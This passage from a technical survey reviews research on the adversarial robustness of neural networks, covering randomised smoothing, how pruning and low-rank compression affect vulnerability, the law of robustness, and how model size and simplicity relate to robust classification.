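Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Averaging over the noise in this way smooths the function. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the top two classes receive 90% and 10% of the vote, no change to the image smaller than about 0.64 can alter the result. This guarantee holds only with high probability, because the vote shares are estimates from a sample, and greater certainty requires more passes through the network.

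A guarantee can also be wrong because it was miscalculated. The power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates the slope and overstates the guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that reported 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST, although attacks within the stated distance succeeded on too many images for that figure to be true. Even when a guarantee is valid, it shows only that the label will stay the same within that distance, and the label may still be wrong.

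### Comparison with adversarial training

The table compares CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The figures for attacked networks come from Croce and colleagues.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% under attack |
| Adversarial, 2019 | 90.83% | 69.24% under attack |
| Adversarial, best listed | 95.54% | 84.97% under attack |
| LipNeXt | 92.7% | at most 55.8% guaranteed |

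Hu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a distance of 108/255, or about 0.42, and certified accuracy cannot be higher at a larger distance. The gap of about 29 points between LipNeXt and the best adversarially trained network exaggerates the difference in robustness, because accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower limit.

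For the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the highest accuracy under attack that Croce and colleagues list is 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. Brau and colleagues still gave this result as the record in October 2026. The best methods on the list reached 59.5% in 2019, 65.9% in 2020 and 71.1% in 2023. The network that scored 75.28% in Bunzel's survey is probably one that Croce and colleagues list with the same clean accuracy but at 73.10% under a stronger attack.

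LipNeXt's guarantees don't cover this whole budget, which allows ℓ2 changes of up to about 1.7. Adversarial training also has limits. Training the record network took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers' formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that reaching this would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

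Penalising sensitivity directly comes fairly close to adversarial training on ImageNet. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) penalises the gradient of the loss at unaltered images. Croce and colleagues list a Swin-B transformer trained this way at 51.56% robust accuracy for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The best adversarially trained Swin-B on their list reaches 56.16%, but its clean accuracy is slightly lower, at 76.16% against 77.76%.

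## Are low-rank and sparse networks easier or harder to attack?

A penalty on sensitivity limits how much a network magnifies changes to its input. Compression makes a network simpler in another sense, by reducing the memory and computation it needs. Compression could protect a network by removing directions that an attacker might use, or expose it by concentrating the remaining weight in a few very sensitive directions, and researchers have found evidence of both effects.

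### Pruning and low-rank factorisation

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, which makes the network sparse. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in a matrix. Structured pruning removes whole units or filters, so the matrices become smaller and faster to multiply.

Low-rank factorisation replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million weights, but a 1,000 × 50 matrix and a 50 × 1,000 matrix have only 100,000 between them. The usual starting point is the singular value decomposition,

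W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies the input's component along vᵢ by the singular value σᵢ and outputs the result in the direction uᵢ. Keeping only the terms with the r largest singular values gives a matrix of rank r.

A network is compressible if a few units or singular values account for nearly all the magnitude of its weights, so that removing the rest barely changes its output. Adding a penalty during training can encourage this. Group lasso penalises the length of each row of a weight matrix, which pushes whole rows, and so whole units, towards zero. Nuclear norm regularisation penalises the sum of the singular values, which pushes the smaller ones towards zero.

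### Reasons to expect compression to help

Removing singular values cannot increase a layer's largest amplification. If an engineer sets 96 of a layer's 100 equal singular values to zero, changes along 96 input directions no longer affect the output, while changes along the other four have the same effect as before. A random change to the input then typically has a fifth of its original effect (√(4/100) = 0.2). But an attacker who knows the network can still put the whole change into the four remaining directions.

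Compressed networks also have less capacity to memorise noise. Memorising noise made Nakkiran's network vulnerable when it fitted wrongly labelled black and white images. Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, give a mathematical reason to expect low-rank networks to overfit less. For a network with n inputs and m hidden units, their upper bound on the gap between training and test error is proportional to √(m + n) if the weight matrix has low rank, and to √(mn) otherwise. With 1,000 of each, the low-rank bound is about 22 times smaller. The result applies to error on ordinary test data and does not cover attacks.

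*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) cites several works that found sparsity beneficial. It also cites *Lipschitz constant meets condition number* (2025), which found that moderate sparsity can improve robustness but excessive sparsity makes a network fragile again.

### The same weight in fewer directions

Barsbey and colleagues argue that compressible networks are easier to attack because they concentrate their weight. They compare matrices with the same Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights or, equivalently, of the squared singular values. Because the norm is fixed, if some singular values shrink, others must grow.

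The table compares three 100 × 100 matrices, each with a Frobenius norm of 10. The squared singular values of each matrix add up to 100, but this total is divided among them differently. The image has length 10 and is spread evenly over all 100 input directions, while the attack has length 1.

| Non-zero singular values | Largest amplification | Length of the output for the image | Largest change the attack can cause |
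|---|---|---|---|
| 100, each equal to 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 4, each equal to 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 1, equal to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The image's output has the same length in all three cases, because the low-rank matrices magnify a small part of the image and erase the rest. The attacker can put the entire change where the matrix magnifies most, so at rank 1, a change one-tenth the size of the image can cancel its output completely.

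This disadvantage depends on how much of the image lies within the four directions that the rank-4 matrix keeps. If all of it did, the output would have length 50, and an attack could change the output by only a tenth of its length, as with the full-rank matrix. A low-rank layer is therefore less vulnerable if training aligns it with the directions in which images vary.

### The theorem

The general result uses two measures of concentration. Take a matrix W with h rows and h columns. Let its k largest singular values make up a share 1 − η of the sum of all its singular values, and let the k-th largest be 1 − β times the largest. Then

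largest amplification ≤ (1 − η)/(1 − β) × (√h/k) × ‖W‖_F,

where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. For a fixed Frobenius norm, this limit rises when fewer singular values dominate (k falls), when they dominate more completely (η falls), or when they become more unequal (β rises).

A rising upper limit does not prove that the amplification itself rises. For the three matrices above, the formula gives limits of 1, 25 and 100, although no matrix can amplify by more than its Frobenius norm, which is 10. A second result in the paper's appendix supports the argument better:

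largest amplification ≥ √((1 − hη²)/k) × ‖W‖_F.

This lower limit gives exactly 1, 5 and 10.

For ℓ∞ attacks, a matrix's largest amplification is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one row, and the theorem has a corresponding version for matrices in which a few rows dominate. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix whose weights are all ±0.1 has absolute row sums of 10. If four rows have weights of ±0.5 and the rest are zero, the sum of squared weights is the same, but those four rows have absolute sums of 50.

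Barsbey and colleagues extend the theorem to whole networks by multiplying the limits for each layer and correcting for how well the layers' sensitive directions line up. The correction is needed because a change magnified by one layer can disappear if the next layer removes changes in that direction. They tested the bound on a network with two hidden layers, trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, while varying the rank of the weight matrices. The bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured increase in loss under attack, but was about ten times as large as that increase.

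### Experiments with compressible networks

To test the mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with 400 hidden units on MNIST digits. They raised the nuclear norm penalty while holding the first layer's Frobenius norm fixed. The more compressible networks kept their clean accuracy better when small singular values were removed, but their accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the largest singular values. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, 100 attacks on an ordinary network used all 20 of its strongest directions, while attacks on a compressible one concentrated on a few.

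They then fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers with a penalty that favours a few dominant rows. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Strength of the penalty | ViT on CIFAR-10, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin on SVHN, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
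| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin transformer lost about 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy, so a general loss of ability cannot explain the result. These networks were compressible, but nothing had been removed from them yet.

Adversarial training made ResNet-18s more robust overall, but their robustness still declined as they became more compressible, in almost the same pattern as under ordinary training. These networks were trained on CIFAR-10, with half the images in each batch attacked at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Low-rank networks trained against ℓ2 attacks gave similar results.

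Greater compressibility in a network trained on CIFAR-100 also reduced its robustness on a new task, CIFAR-10, when the researchers froze the network and trained only a new last layer.

Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which fool a network on many images at once. Increasing only the Frobenius norm made networks easier to attack one image at a time, but not with universal perturbations. This supports the explanation that compressibility creates a few directions to which the network is sensitive for most inputs.

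### Kinds and amounts of sparsity

Sparsity does not always concentrate weight this way. Suppose each row of the 100 × 100 matrix has a single weight of 1, each in a different column. The matrix is then 99% zeros and still has a Frobenius norm of 10, but its row sums are only 1, compared with 10 when the weight is spread evenly. This kind of sparsity makes the layer less sensitive to ℓ∞ attacks, whereas using only four rows makes it more sensitive.

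Experiments support this distinction. An ℓ1 penalty, which pushes individual weights towards zero, could offset the harm from a few dominant rows but not from a few dominant singular values.

The effect on robustness also depends on the amount of compression. Barsbey and colleagues found that standard group lasso slightly improved a ResNet-18's robustness at very low strengths and reduced it at higher ones. Group lasso shrinks all the weights as well as concentrating them, and at low strengths the benefit of shrinking them may outweigh the harm of concentrating them. This could help explain why moderate sparsity sometimes protects a network while extreme sparsity does not.

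Preparing a network for pruning still helps if someone is going to prune it. The researchers compared two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, one ordinary and one made compressible by a penalty. Before pruning, the ordinary network had higher clean and robust accuracy than the compressible one had at any stage, but its accuracy fell much faster as they removed more filters. Further training after pruning did not solve the problem, even when it included attacks, because robust accuracy then fell much faster than clean accuracy with more pruning.

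Adversarial pruning methods take robustness into account when deciding what to remove. Barsbey and colleagues found that two such methods, both of which remove whole structures, kept the layers' largest amplifications lower than ordinary pruning did, although neither explicitly limits them. One of the two used no adversarial training. But as a group, adversarial pruning methods have shown only marginal benefits over simpler pruning in the benchmarks the paper cites.

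Two changes based on the theorem also reduced the loss of clean and robust accuracy from pruning. The first was to remove a similar share of the total weight from each layer instead of the same share of filters. The second was to penalise differences in size among each layer's largest filters during training, which reduces β. The researchers caution that it may be impossible to remove the danger entirely.

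### Weight decay can also lower the rank

Chen and colleagues show how weight decay can produce low-rank matrices in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a single output and squared-error loss. Each example contributes a rank-1 matrix to the gradient of the first layer's weights. Suppose training reaches a point where the gradient, including weight decay, is zero for every possible batch. Swapping one example for another then can't change the batch's total, so every example must contribute the same rank-1 matrix. The weight-decay term, which is a multiple of the weight matrix, has to cancel that contribution, so the weight matrix has rank 1 too. If the gradients are only close to zero, the weight matrix is close to a rank-1 matrix.

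Stevinson and colleagues tested whether weight decay affects adversarial attacks. They trained vision transformers with a 384-dimensional final layer on CIFAR-10 and measured the layer's effective dimension, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variation in its activity. They also measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes, as in their experiments with a narrow layer.

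| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

Stronger weight decay packed the class directions into fewer dimensions, as in superposition, and attacks correlated more strongly with the overlaps between those directions. This correlation describes the structure of attacks rather than how often they succeed, so it could rise without robust accuracy falling.

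This experiment therefore does not show that weight decay makes networks easier to attack. Weight decay also shrinks the weights, whereas the matrix example holds their total size fixed. Stevinson and colleagues add that rank alone does not determine an attack, because two layers of the same rank can arrange their class directions differently.

### Controlling the condition number

The condition number κ of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest non-zero one. It measures how unevenly the matrix treats the directions it keeps. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, connect it to relative sensitivity,

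(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖) ÷ (‖δ‖ / ‖x‖),

which compares the proportional change in a network's output with the proportional change in its input. They limit this quantity by multiplying the condition numbers of all the layers and activation functions.

This limit can fail for a low-rank layer if the layer erases part of the image. All three matrices in the earlier example have a condition number of 1, but their relative sensitivities for the evenly spread image are 1, 5 and 10. A low condition number is therefore not enough to make a low-rank network as robust as a full-rank one.

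It can still help at a fixed rank. Schotthöfer and colleagues write each weight matrix as USVᵀ, where S is a small r × r matrix and the columns of U and V are at right angles and have length 1. During training, they repeatedly add new directions, train S, and discard the directions with the smallest singular values. They also add to the loss a multiple of

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖_F, where α² = ‖S‖_F²/r.

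Here α² is the average squared singular value, so the penalty is zero when all the singular values are equal. For singular values of 8, 4, 4 and 2, the squares are 64, 16, 16 and 4, which gives R ≈ 46 and κ = 4. Making all four values equal to 5 leaves the Frobenius norm at 10 but reduces R to 0, κ to 1 and the largest amplification from 8 to 5. Reducing the largest amplification to 1 with the same Frobenius norm would require all 100 directions.

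The table gives accuracy under a single-step ℓ2 attack of strength 0.3. UCM is a set of aerial photographs. The low-rank VGG networks had about 95% fewer parameters than the uncompressed ones, and the low-rank ViTs had 73% to 88% fewer. Clean accuracy differed by less than one point within each row.

| Data and network | Uncompressed | Low-rank | Low-rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, VGG16 | 55.0% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
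| UCM, VGG11 | 39.5% | 28.9% | 32.9% |
| UCM, ViT | 89.7% | 62.5% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 35.0% | 28.7% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 31.8% | 21.6% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 32.1% | 30.3% | 38.1% |

Low-rank training reduced robustness in every row. The penalty always recovered some of the lost robustness, but it made only one of the six networks more robust than the uncompressed version. These figures come from single-step attacks, which are weak, so stronger attacks could lower them or change their order.

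Controlling the singular values during training can matter more for robustness than the amount of compression. Under a different single-step attack on CIFAR-10, low-rank training with the penalty removed 94% of the parameters and gave 54.2% accuracy, about the same as the uncompressed network's 53.7%. An earlier method that prunes singular values removed only 80% and gave 29.3%.

Attacks designed for one network can make another look safer than it is. When Schotthöfer and colleagues attacked UCM images using the uncompressed VGG16, the strongest attack reduced that network's accuracy to 33.2%. The low-rank network classified 76.0% of the same attacked images correctly, or 84.8% with the penalty. Compression protected against an attacker who did not know about it, but in the earlier results the low-rank network was more vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

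### Low-rank language models

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, reached a more favourable conclusion about compression. They applied low-rank factorisation to trained language models and measured how much accuracy fell from ordinary texts to altered versions in AdvGLUE++, an existing collection of attacks. The tasks were judging a review's sentiment, recognising duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

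The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points. The percentage after "Low-rank" is the share of the singular values' sum that the researchers kept, using plain singular value decomposition.

| Model | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| Low-rank, 70% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| Low-rank, 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
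| Low-rank, 70% | 17.3 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Low-rank, 50% | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| Low-rank, 30% | −3.5 | 1.6 | 13.4 |

Asante and colleagues attribute the smaller falls to a lower condition number κ, the ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its smallest. If a layer has singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, removing the last two reduces κ from 100 to 2. The largest amplification stays at 10 because the remaining singular values don't change. The other theory compares layers at a fixed Frobenius norm, where lower rank forces the remaining singular values to grow, so the two theories do not contradict each other.

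However, the measurements are weak evidence of robustness. Asante and colleagues report only how much accuracy fell, not the accuracy on ordinary texts, and a model that guesses at random would show no fall. The negative figures mean that a model did better on the attacked texts than on the originals, which is hard to explain as resistance to attack.

Results on another task, judging whether actions are morally wrong, suggest that compression did considerable damage. The accuracy of LLaMA-2 13B fell from 52.9% to 12.8% when the researchers kept singular values adding up to 50% of the total. With worked examples in the prompt, it fell from 63.1% to 56.7%. The attacks also came from a fixed collection and were not tailored to the compressed models, so the attack results don't show how well those models would resist an attacker who knew about the compression.

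## Does robust classification need a more complex function?

Compressed networks were often easier to attack than full-size ones, so robustness may require complexity. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the idea with points in a plane. A straight line separates the two classes, but an ℓ∞ attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it, and the line cuts through some of the squares. A boundary that keeps every square on the correct side has to bend. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves that two artificial tasks require a more complex function for robust classification than for ordinary classification.

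### A task that no linear classifier solves robustly

In the first task, the label y is +1 or −1, and the input is a list of n numbers. Each number equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A single number predicts the label barely better than chance, but many together predict it well. For n = 10,000, the signed sum y·(x₁ + … + xₙ) has a mean of 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 and a standard deviation of about 100. A linear classifier that predicts y from the sign of x₁ + … + xₙ is therefore right 97.7% of the time.

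Random noise of up to 0.5 per number mostly cancels out, so it lowers this accuracy only to about 97.3%. An attacker who moves every number by 0.5 in the harmful direction shifts the sum by 5,000, which is 25 times the mean signed sum, and fools the classifier almost every time.

Choosing different weights does not solve the problem. The attack lowers a linear score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, while the correct label's average lead is at most 0.02 times that sum. A linear classifier that uses fewer numbers can resist the attack better but loses its accuracy, as the table shows for classifiers with equal weights.

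| Numbers used | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | almost 0% |

With one number, a change of 0.5 cannot turn +1 into a negative value. With three, the classifier stays correct under attack only if all three numbers match the label. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier's error rate under attack stays above a fixed value, no matter how long the list is.

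A non-linear classifier can round each number to +1 or −1 before adding them up. Rounding undoes any change of 0.5, so accuracy under attack is also 97.7%. This takes little extra complexity, since two ReLU units per number are enough:

ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1

equals −1 for any x up to −0.5 and +1 for any x from 0.5 upwards. The robust classifier has more linear pieces than the plain sum and twice its maximum slope. The slope does no harm because it lies between −0.5 and 0.5, a range that the attacked numbers never enter.

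Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in real networks could have the same cause. A function that is both accurate and robust might exist for the task, though current networks do not learn one.

### A fragile cue that hides a hard problem

Rounding adds little complexity, but Nakkiran's second task shows that the extra complexity can be enormous. Let z be a list of n bits and g a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every such list. The label is g(z), and the input consists of z and one extra number, ε·g(z). A classifier that reads only the extra number never makes a mistake.

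An attacker with a budget of ε can set the extra number to zero for every input. A change that small cannot turn a 0 into a 1, so the classifier can still read the bits, but it now has to compute g(z) from them. If g assigns its outputs at random, the classifier needs something like a table with an entry for each of the 2ⁿ lists, or about 10³⁰ entries for n = 100. A robust classifier exists, but any method that takes much less than exponential time is barely more accurate than guessing.

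These examples prove that a task can have an accurate simple classifier and a robust complex one but no robust simple one, though they don't show that classifying photographs is such a task. Nakkiran concedes that such a hard function is unlikely in nature, and suggests a milder version in which g is only too hard for networks of a certain size. The robust cue can also be the simpler one. In the earlier example with two measurements, the classifier that ignored the fragile measurement used fewer inputs and was more robust, although it was less accurate.

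Nakkiran lists two other possible reasons why current methods fail. Finding a robust classifier may take more data or more computation than finding an ordinary one, even if the robust one is no more complex.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, take a more general approach and ask how many parameters a smooth function needs. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy labelled points in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. Then, ignoring constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

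√(nd/p).

Fitting n values takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. With that many parameters the bound is of order 1, which counts as smooth if the inputs have a typical length of 1. With 1.54 million parameters it is 10, and with 50,000 it is about 55. A model that fits the data therefore cannot be simple both in having few parameters and in being smooth.

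For random labels of +1 and −1, the argument has three steps:

1. In many high-dimensional distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant. The probability that it differs much from its average is at most about exp(−d/L²). This property is called isoperimetry.
2. A function that fits both labels must be far from its average on a fair share of the n points. The probability that a given function fits them all is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
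3. A model with p parameters of limited size can compute roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least of order nd/p.

The bound is close to the best possible, because a function can fit the data smoothly with n(d + 1) numbers by placing a gentle bump of the right height at each training point. That function is zero everywhere else, so it is useless on new images. The law is about fitting the training data and has no direct implications for how well a function generalises.

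Its assumptions also limit how far the theorem applies to real networks. The labels must contain noise, and the model must fit some of it. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the conclusion might not hold if training stops at the noise level. The theorem also measures smoothness in the ℓ2 norm for a numerical output, whereas the standard attacks on classifiers use ℓ∞.

The number of pixels probably overstates d as well, since photographs vary in far fewer directions. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. If that figure applied to CIFAR-10, nd would be only 2 million. For MNIST, they assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, so a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, the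 same calculation gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than robust networks had at the time. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

The law is weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of order √(n/p) for arbitrary distributions, which falls to order 1 with only 50,000 parameters for CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that 50,000 parameters are enough, but it doesn't prove that they are.

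Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sufficiently smooth function that fits part of the noise must have a higher loss under attack on new examples than on the training set. The paper's general lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is of order n^(1/d) and does not depend on the number of parameters. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, which is hardly a restriction.

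Having enough parameters does not make a network robust either. Vardi and colleagues found that ordinary training produced vulnerable networks at every width they tried. For pruned networks, the parameter count in the law is roughly the number of remaining weights, so pruning raises the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. This is another reason to expect extreme compression to reduce robustness, at least in networks that fit noisy labels.

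### Larger networks in adversarial training

Experiments show more directly that adversarial training benefits from larger networks. Mądry and colleagues started with a very small MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. As the networks grew, they fitted the attacked images better.

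The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that with ordinary training, larger networks resisted single-step attacks better, but PGD still reduced accuracy to zero at every size. It describes PGD training as useless for low-capacity models and more effective as capacity grows.

The gains continued with deeper networks. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), which presents a faster form of adversarial training, reports that ResNets with 101 and 152 layers had roughly 4% higher clean and robust accuracy than a 50-layer ResNet. They took about 1.7 and 2.4 times as long to train.

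Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of size systematically. They adversarially trained eight CIFAR-10 networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. For generated images of perfect quality, their formula for the loss is

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

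where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that they fitted to the results. Increasing N reduces only the first term. With good data, the best use of extra computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

A larger network can therefore be less robust than a smaller one trained with the same amount of computation. The previous record network of this type had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Their largest network, the record holder discussed earlier, reached 73.71%.

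The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and corresponds to the predicted limit of about 90% robust accuracy. The attacks account for part of this limit. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best network. They judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had hidden the original object or made the image look like another class. Even a more complex classifier should not keep the original label for these images. Assuming that people would classify the remaining test images correctly, average human accuracy would also be about 90%. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

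Adversarially trained language models also benefit from size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger text classifiers based on the Pythia family of language models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a target level of robustness, although each round of training took more computation. When the training used a weaker attack that inserts random tokens, no model reached the target.

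The evidence on models without adversarial training is mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which score other language models' answers. Attacks that insert sentences succeeded more often as the models grew from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a clearer benefit in 36 image models. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the attack success rate, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data. The attacks were visible changes, such as overlaid shapes and artistic styles, made without access to the network, so the result does not show that size alone protects against small, calculated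 perturbations. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

If larger networks are more robust, that also doesn't show that robust functions are complex. More parameters let a network represent more complicated functions, but according to the law of robustness, they also let it fit the same data more smoothly.

### Varying simplicity in CLIP

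In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), Chang, Wang and Sun varied a network's preference for simple functions while keeping its size fixed. They used CLIP models with three image encoders, two ResNets and a vision transformer (ViT). In the ResNets, they replaced the ReLU with a smoother activation function controlled by a constant β. At β = 1 it is the ordinary ReLU, and lower values round off its corner. In the ViT, they multiplied the layer-normalisation weights by a constant γ. Higher values of γ make the network's function more complex. They then fine-tuned every model on CIFAR-10.

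To check the effect, they gradually changed one frequency band of a photograph towards that of another and added up the changes in the network's score. They then divided the total for low frequencies by the total for high frequencies. For the ResNet-50, this ratio rose from 1.59 at β = 1 to 2.39 at β = 0.7, so "simpler" here means relatively more sensitive to coarse image content. An earlier measure, which adds up the changes as the whole image varies, hardly changed.

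The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-10.1 (a newer set of similar photographs), and under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

| Image encoder | Setting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | β = 1 (more complex) | 96.0% | 90.2% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50 | β = 0.7 (simpler) | 96.7% | 92.3% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-101 | β = 1 (more complex) | 96.9% | 91.6% | 33.9% |
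| ResNet-101 | β = 0.7 (simpler) | 97.0% | 92.3% | 22.7% |
| ViT | γ = 1.2 (more complex) | 97.9% | 93.9% | 22.6% |
| ViT | γ = 0.9 (simpler) | 98.0% | 94.7% | 17.3% |

The simpler models did slightly better on the newer photographs but clearly worse under PGD attacks. Raising γ to 1.5 increased the ViT's accuracy under PGD to 32.5%.

The best setting depended on the data. On wildlife camera photographs, the ResNets did best on average with only slight smoothing (β = 0.9), and the ViT did best when made slightly more complex than the original. On images with noise, blur and similar disturbances, moderate smoothing (β = 0.8) raised average accuracy from 79.7% to 81.3% for the ResNet-50 and from 84.2% to 85.7% for the ResNet-101, but the ViT did best unchanged.

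The results under adversarial attack are less reliable than the results on new photographs. The BIM attack takes many small gradient steps, much like PGD, and should be at least as strong as a single-step attack. Yet the ResNet-50 with β = 1 kept 88.3% accuracy under BIM and only 53.9% under the single-step attack, so BIM was probably badly configured. The 41.2% accuracy under PGD is also suspiciously high for a network without adversarial training, since a well-tuned attack with a similar budget usually reduces the accuracy of such networks to nearly zero.

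Smoother activation functions may have given the attacker more useful gradients, which would make the simpler models look less robust even if their margins were no smaller. The more complex models had no consistent advantage against an attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients. Under that attack, the ResNet-50 did best at β = 0.9, the ResNet-101 at β = 0.8 and the ViT at γ = 1. Chang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack or adversarially trained models, which would have made a better test.

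They also conclude that simpler models resist transferred attacks better, but their experiment varied the model used to create the attacks and kept the model under attack fixed. Attacks created on the simplest ResNet-50 reduced a ResNet-101's accuracy to 53.5%, compared with 55.3% for attacks created on the ordinary ResNet-50. Simpler models were therefore slightly better sources of attacks, but the experiment didn't measure how well they withstand attacks created on other models.

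### Simpler by one measure, more complex by another

A more robust network can accept a simpler set of images for each class but compute a more complex function. In the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied, the images that a more robust network confidently assigned to a class varied in fewer directions. But to exclude the other images, the network must respond to changes in more directions.

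Even the most robust of these networks accepted images that varied in far more directions than real photographs do. CLIP was no more selective, despite its extensive pretraining. The images it strongly matched to a string of random letters varied in about as many directions as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

In Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment, described earlier, the adversarially trained model used 26% fewer autoencoder features to choose the right name to complete a sentence. Elimadi also measured the size of each model's circuit for this task, meaning the set of internal connections that can reproduce the model's behaviour.

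GPT-2 has 32,491 such connections between its attention heads and other components. Elimadi ranked them by their estimated importance, kept the top k, and gave the others the values they would have for a sentence with the two names swapped. If Y is the correct name's lead over the wrong one, the faithfulness of the circuit is

(Y with k connections − Y with none) / (Y with all − Y with none).

The table gives the smallest tested number of connections that reached each level.

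| Faithfulness | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needed more connections than the standard model to reproduce 70% of the behaviour, but only one-eighth as many to reproduce 95%. Elimadi counts a set of connections as a real circuit only if it reproduces at least 85% of the behaviour, and at those levels the robust model's circuit was always the same size or smaller. The tested sizes roughly double at each step, so circuits listed as the same size may differ somewhat. Three other adversarially trained models and a pair of models trained on different text gave similar results at 90% and 95%.

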